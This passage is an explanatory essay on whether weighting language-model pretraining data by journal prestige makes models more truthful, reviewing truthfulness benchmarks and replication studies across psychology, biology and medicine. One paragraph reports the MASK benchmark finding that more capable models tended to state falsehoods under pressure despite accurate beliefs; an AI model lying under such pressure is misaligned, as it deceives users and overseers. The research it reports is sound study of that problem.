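# Does weighting pretraining data by publication prestige make language models more truthful?

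## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their facts from text that their developers select. Developers also decide how often to train the model on each text. One proposal is to raise the share of training text that comes from prestigious scientific journals, on the assumption that their papers are more often true. The question is whether training on more of these papers leads a model to make fewer false statements.

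Suppose a paper in *Nature* reports that a gene variant doubles the risk of depression, while a paper in a specialist psychiatry journal finds no link. The developer has both papers, and no study has yet settled the matter. By default, the developer would train the model on each paper once. It could instead delete the specialist paper, or keep it and train the model on the *Nature* paper five times. That decision may affect the model's answer when a user later asks whether the variant causes depression.

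The proposal applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a corpus of trillions of tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the passage is true. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant using much less text, such as sample conversations and ratings of answers.

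Developers can favour some texts over others in two ways. A quality filter scores documents and drops those below a threshold. A source weight keeps the documents but multiplies the source's natural share of training tokens by a chosen factor. If a group of journals makes up 2% of the corpus and the developer gives it a weight of 3, it makes up 6% of the training tokens, and everything else shrinks from 98% to 94%. A filter amounts to a weight of zero on whatever fails the test. The difference is large for the two depression papers, because a filter that removes the specialist journal also removes the only sign that the finding is in dispute. A filter alone does not rank the documents it keeps. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* that once the corpus is complete, training gives every sample equal importance.

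Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) described an early version of the weighting idea in *Truthful AI*, a long report on building and governing AI systems that avoid falsehoods. They suggested giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists, and less to unreliable content. They regarded this as a more substantive and costly change than rewording the model's instructions or training it further on a small truthful dataset. Their version ranks kinds of text, whereas weighting by prestige ranks papers within a single kind. This is harder because it is easier to tell a journal article from a forum post than a true article from a false one.

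Prestige weighting is attractive mostly because it is practical. A developer cannot check millions of papers, but the journal's name usually comes with the file, and journal scores are public. *Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2024) ranks a corpus of 15.9 billion tokens using only the records of PubMed (a database of biomedical abstracts) and a public website of journal scores. It also cites as a precedent Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text, whose developers left out papers from journals with a low impact factor.

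### What the prestige scores count

Publication prestige is the standing of the journal in which a paper appeared. Four scores could serve as proxies for it, all based on citations.

| Score | What goes into it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Journal impact factor | Average number of citations in one year to the items the journal published in the two years before | The journal |
| SJR (SCImago Journal Rank) | Citations to the journal, with those from highly ranked journals counting for more | The journal |
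| Journal h-index | The largest number *h* such that *h* of the journal's papers have at least *h* citations each | The journal |
| Citation count | Number of later works that cite the paper | The single paper |

The three journal scores give every paper in a journal the same mark, so the *Nature* paper on depression outranks its rival regardless of what either paper says. A big, old journal can build up a high h-index without being especially selective. SJR can fail to separate journals at the bottom. More than a quarter of the abstracts that Laï-king and Paroubek scored had an SJR of exactly zero. A paper's own citation count is specific to that paper, but it starts at zero, so it is useless for new work. Journal rank is also a poor guide to a paper's citation count. *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (Brembs, 2018) gives a coefficient of determination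 of about 0.2, meaning that journal rank accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in citations.

None of these scores measures truth. A citation means that a later author found a paper worth mentioning, sometimes in order to dispute it. Laï-king and Paroubek concede that journal metrics do not necessarily ensure scientific quality, but they hoped that filtering by them would reduce noise. Brembs argues that the impact factor does capture prestige, because despite its technical flaws it closely matches the standing that scientists give the journals in their own fields.

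According to Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the journal impact factor began as a tool to help librarians decide which journals to buy. Scientists then redescribed it as a measure of "scientific impact" in general and began to judge individual articles and authors by it. Lee calls this pattern "inference by false ascent", in which people restate a narrow measure in abstract terms, then apply it to other narrow purposes that nobody tested it for. Setting training weights would be another such purpose. The psychologist Simine Vazire says in *Journal Prestige Can and Should Be Earned* that journals' standing too often rests on flawed metrics or inertia. But she also thinks journals can earn prestige by giving the community concrete signs of their priorities that outsiders can verify. If enough of them did, a prestige weight would carry different information from what it carries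 now.

### What makes a finding reliable

Metascience, the study of how research works and how often it goes wrong, has several ways to ask whether a published claim holds up.

A claim is replicable if a new study with new data supports it, but what counts as support is debatable. In one large set of psychology replications that Lee discusses, 36% succeeded when the new study had to find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and 68% succeeded when the old and new data combined had to show one.

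An effect size is how large a difference or association a study reports, such as the doubled risk in the *Nature* paper. Effect size inflation is the ratio of a published effect to the best later estimate of it. A paper can therefore correctly report that an effect exists while greatly overstating its size.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power also affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. If researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of the other 90, then with 80% power they make 8 real discoveries and raise 4 or 5 false alarms, so about 64% of their positive findings are correct. With 20% power they make 2 real discoveries and still raise 4 or 5 false alarms, so about 31% are correct.

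A retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, is the most visible sign of failure but a rare one. Brembs put retractions at about 0.05% of the literature in 2018, so the absence of a retraction is only weak evidence that a paper is reliable.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

Everyday language also does not clearly separate three properties of a model that source weighting might affect differently. Factual accuracy is the share of a model's factual statements or answers that are correct. Truthfulness here means stating what is true and declining to answer rather than stating something false. Honesty means saying what one believes.

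Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a model that has absorbed a false claim from *Nature* and repeats it in good faith is honest and untruthful. As they acknowledge, a system that never says or believes anything meets all three conditions, so a developer also has to ask for useful answers.

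People disagree about whether language models believe anything. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this question by treating a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to say otherwise. They first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask it about the same fact several times without that pressure, and compare the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, those with more training compute had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). They complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. Prestige weighting aims to make a model's beliefs more accurate, but a model with more accurate beliefs can still misstate them.

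Three benchmarks, or standard tests, come up repeatedly in research on factual accuracy, and each captures a different part of this.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an "imitative falsehood", a false answer that the training text makes probable. "I don't know" counts as truthful, and a separate score records whether answers are informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Ren and colleagues note that this trend has since reversed.

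SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer, and graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and almost never declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer correctly, 29%, but only 36% incorrectly, because it declined the rest. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the set to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers in the key and many repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They consider TruthfulQA too easy to distinguish between the best modern models.

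AA-Omniscience penalises wrong guesses directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, ask 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and tell the model that declining is better than being wrong. Their main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

so a refusal costs nothing and a wrong answer cancels a right one. They also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. In the original test GPT-5, at its high setting, had the joint highest accuracy, 39%, but answered wrongly on 81% of the remainder, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus knew slightly less, at 36%, and came first with 4.8. Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, Gemini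 4 Carbon leads with 54, while Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model at 68%, comes third with 46.

These tests are all poorly suited to measuring how journal prestige affects truthfulness on disputed questions. Wei and colleagues accept only questions with an undisputed answer, and Haas and colleagues deleted questions on which sources conflict. Jackson and colleagues take their answers from publications they consider authoritative. A question about the depression gene dispute could not appear in SimpleQA. If it appeared in AA-Omniscience, one side would already be marked correct, quite possibly the prestigious side.

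### The four premises

The proposal depends on four premises, and it needs every one of them.

1. Prestigious papers are more often true.
2. The weight reaches the claims that matter.
3. The model learns what it reads more often.
4. What the model learns shows in its answers.

The first premise, which concerns science rather than AI, is that when two papers conflict, the one in the more prestigious journal is more likely to be true. This is plausible because prestigious journals reject most submissions, which should filter out some errors. The premise can hold even if *Nature* is sometimes wrong. "True" could mean here that the finding replicates, or that the effect is about as large as the paper says, and a journal might do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

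The second premise is that the claims that affect a model's truthfulness appear mainly in journal papers. A striking result in *Nature* soon turns up in news stories, forum threads and health advice too, where it carries no journal label and gets no extra weight. People also ask about facts that may not appear in journals. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and weighting journals would improve those answers only if the papers also contained the facts or the benefit somehow spread to other topics.

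The third premise is that how often a claim appears in the pretraining data affects whether the model learns it. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) traces factual errors to imbalance in the pretraining corpus, which leaves the model with "low-probability truth" and "high-probability falsehood". The imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA fit this explanation. If frequency is the problem, changing it looks like a natural remedy, but the premise doesn't establish how much training on one paper five times can counter several hundred web pages.

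The fourth premise concerns how what a model has learned relates to what it says, which also depends on post-training and the wording of the request. Lin and colleagues found that different instructions made the same GPT-3 model markedly more or less truthful, with no change to its training text. The instructions barely changed the share of answers that were both true and informative, which suggests that the gain in truthfulness came mostly from saying less. A developer who judged a source weight by truthfulness alone could therefore conclude that it had taught the model something when it had only made the model more reticent.

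## Whether prestigious journals publish more replicable findings

Researchers have tested the first premise, that prestigious papers are more often true, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They have repeated published studies to see whether those from better-known journals succeed more often, traced old claims through the later literature, and scored the quality of the methods directly. They have found little sign of a general advantage for prestigious journals. In psychology and in research on the immune system of fruit flies, the estimates favor less prestigious journals, but they are very uncertain.

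### How often published findings replicate

The best recent base rate comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. The papers covered psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology, and each reported a positive result backed by a statistical test. Research teams took on the studies they had the skills and resources to repeat, which left 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Each team registered its plan in advance, and independent reviewers examined it, along with one of the original authors where one agreed to. The replications were large enough that the median one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size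 originally reported.

About half of the replications succeeded, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and when Tyner and colleagues weighted each paper equally, the rate was 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). For about 40% of papers, the new study found no significant effect, and for about 10% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

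The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from r = 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The share of the variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, which is r squared, fell by 82%. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because any set of only positive results will include some that were large by luck.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 yes-or-no criteria, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure comes from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for its own replication. The lowest comes from checking whether the original estimate falls within the new study's confidence interval, a test that a real but overstated effect will often fail. The 49% figure is also not the share of papers that are true, because a replication can miss a real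 effect, and an effect can replicate even when its original interpretation was wrong, for instance because both studies used the same faulty measure.

These journals were relatively prominent, so the success rate of about one half describes papers that a prestige weight might well favour. Tyner and colleagues say that the rate could be higher or lower in less prominent journals, and they did not look for features that predicted success. They did compare disciplines, and found rates from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure is based on 13 papers, and chance could explain the whole spread.

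In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments published between 2010 and 2015 in the top-ranked journals *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated (62%), and the new effects were on average about half as large as the originals. This rate looks better than the SCORE project's 49%, but with only 21 experiments the 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 79%. Camerer's team also repeated only experiments, whereas SCORE checked 66 of its 164 papers against existing data. At most, the results show that publication in *Nature* or *Science* does not guarantee that a social-science finding will replicate.

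Reliability may also not be a single quality that a journal can have more or less of. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a companion paper from the SCORE programme, compares replicability with reproducibility (getting the same result by rerunning the original analysis on the original data) and robustness (getting a similar result from a different analysis of those data). The correlations between the three ranged from −0.23 to 0.30, although one is probably distorted by how the researchers chose claims for the robustness test. Economics had the lowest replicability of any discipline (43%) but nearly the highest reproducibility (70%), while education had the highest replicability (63%) and the lowest reproducibility (25%). A journal that insists on tidy data and code might therefore publish papers that reproduce very well but replicate no better than other journals'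 papers.

### Impact factor and replication in psychology

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, tested most directly whether prestigious journals publish more replicable findings. They took 190 replication attempts from eight earlier collections, covering papers from 27 journals, and matched each paper with its journal's 2017 impact factor. Eighty of the attempts (42%) had succeeded. Dougherty and Horne then tested whether impact factor predicted success, adjusting for the paper's citations, number of authors, year and area of psychology.

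Findings from journals with higher impact factors were less likely to replicate. The slope on the logarithm of impact factor was −0.82, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of −1.43 to −0.26. If the logarithm is natural, each doubling of impact factor went with about 43% lower odds of replicating (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

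Dougherty and Horne nevertheless treat the result as equivocal because of its Bayes factor. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, here that a link exists and that it doesn't. A value of 1 means the data favour neither, and by a common rule of thumb anything between 1/3 and 3 is uninformative. The Bayes factor for this result was 1.5. When impact factor was the only predictor in the model, it was 1/2.31, which slightly favours no link. A Bayes factor can be close to 1 even when the credible interval excludes zero, because it also penalises a hypothesis for allowing many slopes that the data then ruled out.

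Only eight of the 190 papers came from journals with an impact factor above 10. Excluding them made the negative link steeper and raised the Bayes factor to 6.6. Any pattern therefore lies among ordinary and moderately prestigious psychology journals, and the analysis provides little evidence about *Nature*. The sample was also not representative of psychology, because the earlier projects had chosen their studies for their own reasons, and Dougherty and Horne did not register their analysis in advance. A paper's citation count was no better a guide to replication, with the evidence favouring no link by about 13 to 1.

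One possible reason a more selective journal might publish less replicable work is that it prefers surprising findings. Dougherty and Horne had ratings of how surprising the original finding was for 100 of the replications. The more surprising findings tended to replicate less often, although this result too was statistically equivocal, and they were slightly more common in journals with higher impact factors. Surprising findings could replicate less often because fewer of the hypotheses behind them are true. In the earlier example with 80% power, 10 of the 100 hypotheses were true and about 64% of positive findings were correct. If a journal prefers bolder hypotheses, of which only 5 in 100 are true, only about 46% of positive findings are correct, even though every study is just as well run. An editor could offset this by demanding stronger evidence for surprising claims.

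Dougherty and Horne tested whether more prestigious journals publish stronger evidence. They used a dataset that an earlier team had built with statcheck, a program that reads the statistics in psychology papers and recalculates them. For each of nearly 300,000 significant results, they used these statistics to estimate the probability that the effect was real. This probability fell from about 0.90 in the journals with the lowest impact factors to about 0.87 in those with the highest. Significant results in the more prestigious journals also had p-values slightly closer to the 5% threshold. The differences are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if prestigious journals required stronger evidence.

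The same dataset provides the only clear evidence in favour of prestigious journals. Dougherty and Horne checked 667,208 statistical tests in 45,144 articles for errors that changed whether a result was significant, and found at least one in about one article in eight. They counted 8,515 results wrongly reported as significant and 1,589 wrongly reported as non-significant. The error rate fell from roughly 4 per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under 2 per 100 in the highest. Nearly all of this improvement came between impact factors of 0 and 2, and the rate was flat above 2. A developer could use this finding to justify caution about the lowest-ranked journals, but it gives no reason to prefer a journal with an impact factor of 40 to one with an impact factor of 4.

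None of these links explained much. The models explained about 2.1% of the variation in errors, 0.5% of the variation in strength of evidence and 2.2% of the variation in replication success. Most of the 2.1% must come from the control variables rather than the impact factor, because models that used citation counts or the number of authors instead explained the same share, although neither of those predicted errors.

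### Fifty years of fruit-fly immunology

The closest equivalent for laboratory biology is *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, a survey of one small field, research on the immune system of the fruit fly *Drosophila* from 1959 to 2011. Lemaitre and colleagues extracted 1,006 major claims from 400 papers and checked each against the rest of the literature, using their own knowledge of the field and comments that other specialists left on a public website. Several laboratories then ran new experiments on 45 claims that nobody had followed up. In the end, 61% of the claims counted as verified and 7% as challenged, meaning that later work contradicted them. Another 24% remained untested, and the rest had mixed or partial support.

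In journals with an impact factor below 10, 5.8% of claims were challenged. The share was 7.8% in journals with an impact factor between 10 and 50, and 12.9% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, which the team calls "trophy journals". The odds of a challenge were 2.4 times as high in trophy journals as in low-impact ones, with a 95% interval of 1.06 to 5.40. But only 62 claims came from trophy journals, and eight of them were challenged. At the low-impact rate, three or four would have been. Journals between 10 and 50 had the largest share of verified claims, which doesn't fit the idea that papers simply get better or worse as prestige rises.

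The laboratory's university mattered more than the journal. Among claims from the world's top 50 universities, 15.8% were challenged, compared with 3.9% of those from institutions outside the ranking, such as hospitals and research institutes. If laboratories at elite universities also publish more often in elite journals, the university explains some of the journal's apparent effect. In the first version of the paper, the odds ratio for trophy journals fell to 1.63 (interval 0.66 to 3.88) after adjustment. In the revised version, it is 1.75 (0.59 to 4.91), and the ratio for top universities is 3.68 (1.50 to 9.28). The adjusted data are therefore compatible with trophy journals being much worse than low-impact ones, or somewhat better.

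The size of the journal effect also depends on how Lemaitre and colleagues analyse the data. When they treated each article as one unit, instead of each claim, the odds ratio for trophy journals rose to 2.90 and became statistically significant. When they replaced the three tiers with the impact factor itself, each doubling was associated with 1.51 times the odds of a challenge, which was also significant. Extrapolating that slope to *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* gives an odds ratio of about 4.8. They rightly distrust this figure because the slope comes mostly from journals with impact factors between 2 and 12. All these analyses suggest that claims in prestigious journals are challenged more often, but they use the same claims, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent datasets would be.

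### Are prestigious papers just tested more?

A defender of prestige weighting could reasonably reply to the fruit-fly figures that mistakes in *Nature* come to light because more people read it and more laboratories build on what it publishes. A wrong claim in an obscure journal may go unnoticed for decades because nobody cares enough to check it.

The fruit-fly data partly support this. Nearly 30% of the claims in low-impact journals had never been tested, compared with 14% in the middle tier and 18% in the trophy journals. In the table below, the first two columns are from Lemaitre and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from those.

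| Journals | Challenged | Never tested | Challenged, among tested claims | Wrong, if half the untested claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact (below 10) | 5.8% | 29.3% | 8.2% | 20% |
| High impact (10 to 50) | 7.8% | 13.9% | 9.1% | 15% |
| *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* | 12.9% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 22% |

Leaving out the untested claims narrows the gap between the top and bottom journals only a little. The result changes much more if the untested claims are wrong more often than the tested ones, as some evidence suggests. Of the 45 previously untested claims that the laboratories tested, 38 failed. The team had picked 31 because they already looked suspicious, and all of them failed. It had picked the other 14 because they were easy to test, and half of those failed. If half of all the untested claims were wrong, the trophy journals would do almost as well as the low-impact ones,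 and the middle tier would do best.

The estimate of half may well be too pessimistic, since it rests on 14 claims. Of the 240 untested claims, the team judged 111 consistent with current knowledge and 22 inconsistent, and could not classify the other 107. Still, the exercise shows how much the ranking depends on claims that nobody has direct evidence about.

One of the paper's reviewers made a related objection to the statistical model, which groups untested claims with verified ones. If claims in minor journals attract less attention, those journals will look more reliable because nobody checked. When Lemaitre and colleagues dropped the untested claims at the reviewer's request, the odds ratio for trophy journals fell from 1.75 to 1.47, while the ratio for top universities changed little, from 3.68 to 3.34. They kept the original model as their main one because follow-up is not random,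 and excluding claims without it could introduce its own bias. That is true, but the reviewer has the better argument, because treating untested claims as sound builds in the bias that the defender of prestige complains about.

The same reviewer noted another weakness, which is that 38 of the 69 challenged claims failed in the project's own experiments, whereas almost all of the verified claims were confirmed in published papers. Scientists may find it easier to publish a confirmation than a contradiction, so the literature probably makes the field look more reliable than it is. It is hard to say how this affects the comparison between journals.

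### Measures that do not depend on scrutiny

One way around this problem is to assess how well researchers did the work, which does not depend on how many people later read it. Brembs argued against prestigious journals mainly on this basis, using reviews and automated checks of thousands of papers.

The most striking example comes from crystallography. Researchers in this field pass X-rays through a crystal to work out the shape of a molecule, then build a computer model of it. Brown and Ramaswamy scored these models partly on how far the distances between atoms departed from known values. The models published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and the *EMBO Journal* were significantly worse than average. The score takes complexity into account, which matters because these journals presumably publish more difficult molecules.

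The evidence on statistical power is less uniform. Among 650 neuroscience studies, power was unrelated to impact factor. In cognitive neuroscience and social psychology the relation was negative, and Dougherty and Horne put the correlations at about −0.42. A journal that publishes low-powered studies will tend to publish more false positives, even if its editors are otherwise careful.

Two standard precautions in animal research are to assign animals to the treatment and control groups at random and to have outcomes scored by someone who doesn't know which group an animal was in. Macleod and colleagues checked whether 2,671 papers on treatments for eight diseases mentioned these precautions. Papers in higher-ranked journals mentioned random assignment less often than other papers, and mentioned blind scoring about as often. A laboratory may have randomised without reporting it, but a reader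 or a language model has only the text to go on. Some prestigious journals allow little room for methods, which could account for part of the gap.

Brembs also cites two kinds of clerical error. The first occurs when Excel converts gene names into dates. Journals with above-average rates of this error rank higher than the rest, though the researchers who found this suspect that those journals publish longer lists of genes. The second is the misreported significance test, which Szucs and Ioannidis found more often in higher-ranked journals, across 18 journals in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Dougherty and Horne found the reverse, and their result deserves more weight because their dataset covers far more articles and their model adjusts for the number of tests in each paper and the area of psychology.

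Some evidence does favor higher-ranked journals. Bik and colleagues searched biomedical papers for duplicated images, a sign of carelessness or fraud, and found fewer of them in higher-ranked journals. Brembs suggests that these journals may have better software for catching duplicates. Even if so, a developer choosing training text would benefit from the cleaner papers. In medicine, two studies found that papers in higher-ranked journals met more of the criteria for good clinical evidence, and two found no such link.

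Brembs goes too far in writing that no study favours the higher-ranked journals, since the two positive studies in medicine appear to do so. Several of the measures are also only loosely related to whether a paper's main claim is true. A garbled gene name in a supplementary spreadsheet may not affect the conclusion, and a crystal structure that fits poorly in places can still show correctly how a protein works. The evidence makes it hard to believe that prestigious journals are generally much more careful, but it is weaker support for the idea that they are worse. Brembs accepts that none of the reported effects amounts to an obvious difference between journals.

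### Clinical medicine

The best results for prestigious papers come from studies of medical treatments. Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, searched medical journals with an impact factor above 14 for studies with more than 2,000 citations. They found 89, 80 of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They then searched for later work on the same treatment, condition, comparison and outcome that had either a stronger design or at least as many patients.

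They found a suitable replication for 24 of the 89, and the original result held up in 20 (83%). A result counted as holding up if the confidence intervals of the original and later estimates overlapped and, where the original effect was significant, the later one was significant in the same direction. The original effects were on average 1.03 times as large as the later ones (95% interval 0.88 to 1.21), so there was no sign of systematic exaggeration. Some of the four failures did not reflect badly on the original study. In one early cancer-drug trial, tumours shrank in 13% of patients, while the later estimate was 27%, so the intervals did not overlap even though the drug turned out to work better than first reported.

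These figures are better than older ones. John Ioannidis did a similar exercise in 2005 for studies from 1990 to 2003 and found that 44% had held up, 16% had been contradicted, 16% had overstated their effects and 24% had no replication. About 58% of the studies that had been retested held up. Da Costa and colleagues point to changes since then that could have helped. Many countries now require researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts, which makes it harder to change the outcome afterwards, and journals publish more trials that found no effect.

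However, the 83% covers only the 24 of 89 studies that had an eligible replication, and these were not a random sample. They included all seven of the small, early-stage trials but only 17 of the 81 randomised trials. Most of the replications were also meta-analyses, which combine several studies. These could include the original study as long as it supplied less than half of the patients, so some agreement was built in.

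A bigger limitation for prestige weighting is that every study in the sample came from a high-impact journal. Without ordinary journals for comparison, nobody can tell whether the journal affected the result. Most of these studies were randomised trials of drugs for cancer or heart disease. A well-run, preregistered trial of that kind might have held up just as well in a less famous journal. The *New England Journal of Medicine* may be a useful label for a developer mainly because it publishes many such trials.

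### How much a weight could gain or lose

The answer therefore seems to vary by field. The paper linking a gene variant to depression belongs to psychiatric genetics, where Brembs reports that higher-ranked journals overstated effects more. A developer who had read only about clinical trials might still trust the *Nature* paper over the specialist journal. A single weight for all prestigious journals would likewise apply one field's reputation to another.

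The link between impact factor and replicability can still matter for weighting pretraining data, even though impact factor explains little of the variation between papers. Explained variance measures how well impact factor predicts whether a single paper will replicate. A source weight acts on the average of many papers, which can shift even when individual predictions are poor.

A rough calculation shows how much weighting by prestige could change the share of replicable findings in the training text. Suppose that half of the papers in a corpus come from prestigious journals, that half of the findings replicate, and that prestige explains 2.2% of the variation in replication, as impact factor did for Dougherty and Horne. Then about 57% of findings would replicate in one group of journals and 43% in the other. If the developer raised the share of prestigious papers from 50% to 75%, and findings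 in prestigious journals replicated more often, the share of replicable findings would rise from 50% to about 54%. It would fall to about 46% if they replicated less often, as Dougherty and Horne's estimate suggests.

The fruit-fly figures imply an even smaller change. *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* supplied about 6% of the fruit-fly claims. Training on each of those claims three times, and on every other claim once, would raise their share to about 16%. If the unadjusted rates held, the share of challenged claims in the training text would rise from 6.9% to 7.5%.

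## Whether prestigious journals overstate effect sizes

The median correlation dropped from 0.25 to 0.10 in the SCORE replications, which suggests that published effects are often too large. Compared with other papers, those in prestigious journals seem to overstate effects more in psychiatric genetics, about as much in economics, and perhaps less in clinical trials.

### How selection inflates effects without any cheating

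Suppose many teams run the same experiment honestly. Each compares two groups and reports a standardised effect, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). The true effect is small, at 0.2. By chance, some teams get a higher figure and some a lower one, but the average across all the teams is about right. If journals publish only the positive results that are statistically significant, the low estimates go unpublished and the average of the published ones is too high. Geneticists call this the "winner's curse". According to *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension*, larger samples can reduce or eliminate it.

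If the chance errors follow a bell curve, the average published effect is

true effect + SE × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (threshold − true effect) / SE.

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true effect. The threshold is the smallest estimate that journals will publish, so *a* is how far above the true effect an estimate must be to get published, in standard errors. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*. Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *a*, so 1 − Φ(a) is the share of studies that journals publish. Dividing φ(a) by this share gives how far published estimates exceed the true effect on average, in standard errors, and multiplying by SE converts the result to the units of the effect.

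With 50 people in each group, the standard error is about √(2/50) = 0.2. A positive result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 0.392, so *a* is (0.392 − 0.2)/0.2 = 0.96. At that point, the normal curve's height is 0.252 and the area to the right is 0.169, a ratio of 1.49. The average published effect is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.49, or about 0.50, which is two and a half times the true effect of 0.2.

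With 500 people in each group, the standard error is 0.063 and the threshold falls to 0.124, below the true effect. As a result, 89% of the studies are published, and the average published effect is about 0.21.

This kind of selection makes small published studies report larger effects than large ones. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M) and sign (Type S) errors* (2023) finds this pattern in 17% of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution, and cites rates of 7–18% in medicine and 13–25% in psychology. These rates are probably underestimates, because the usual test can miss a moderate bias about four times in five when a meta-analysis contains only ten studies.

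Other errors can make estimates too small. Random misclassification, such as recording some exposed farm workers as unexposed, often shrinks an estimate towards zero, according to the European Food Safety Authority's pesticides panel in *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*. In a small study, the inflation from selection can cancel out or exceed this shrinkage.

### What a selective journal can add

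A prestigious journal may also prefer large effects. Suppose it accepts only estimates above 0.5, and ordinary journals publish the other significant results. With 50 people per group, the average published effect would be 0.59 in the prestigious journal and 0.44 in the ordinary ones. Most of the exaggeration arises because all the journals require significant results. Training a model five times on each paper from the prestigious journal would therefore raise the average published effect in its training text only from 0.50 to 0.55.

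A journal that prefers large effects also favours small studies. With 500 people per group, only about one study in a million would produce an estimate above 0.5 by chance, so almost every study the prestigious journal published on this effect would be small.

Journals that prefer surprising results publish more false positives and can also favour effects that are real but tiny. If the true effect is 0.1 instead of 0.2, statistically significant studies with 50 people per group still report an average effect of 0.48. That is nearly the same as the average when the true effect is 0.2, but it is almost five times the true effect of 0.1.

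Stricter statistical standards don't prevent overstated effect sizes if the studies stay small. If journals required a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05, they would publish fewer false positives, but the published estimates of real effects would be even more inflated.

| Case | True effect | People per group | Smallest estimate published | Share of studies published | Average published effect |
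|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small studies | 0.2 | 50 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 |
| Large studies | 0.2 | 500 | 0.12 | 89% | 0.21 |
| Journal wants large effects | 0.2 | 50 | 0.50 | 7% | 0.59 |
| Journal wants p below 0.005 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.56 | 4% | 0.64 |
| Journal wants surprising effects | 0.1 | 50 | 0.39 | 7% | 0.48 |

A prestigious journal that insisted on large samples could therefore publish more accurate estimates than its rivals, even if its editors favoured surprising results. Brembs, in *Reliable novelty* (2019), suspects that editors of higher-ranked journals emphasise novelty more without a matching increase in rigour. We can't tell from arithmetic alone whether larger samples or a preference for novelty would have the stronger effect.

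### Genetic association studies

The best-known evidence that prestigious journals overstate effect sizes comes from Marcus Munafò and colleagues (2009). They took 81 candidate-gene studies of psychiatric traits, dating from 1990 to 2008, from three meta-analyses. In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene they suspect of influencing a trait and test whether people with one variant of it are more likely to have the trait. Munafò's team divided each study's odds ratio by the pooled odds ratio for the same link between gene and trait, then tested whether this "bias score" rose with the journal's impact factor. Language Log's *The business of newspapers is news* quotes the paper's method and results at length.

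Bias scores rose with impact factor, which accounted for 13% of their variation, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.00002). Brembs reports that sample sizes fell as impact factor rose. We would expect this combination from journals that prefer large effects. Munafò's team thought that small samples were partly to blame for the bias, and advised "particular caution" with first reports of a genetic link in high-impact journals.

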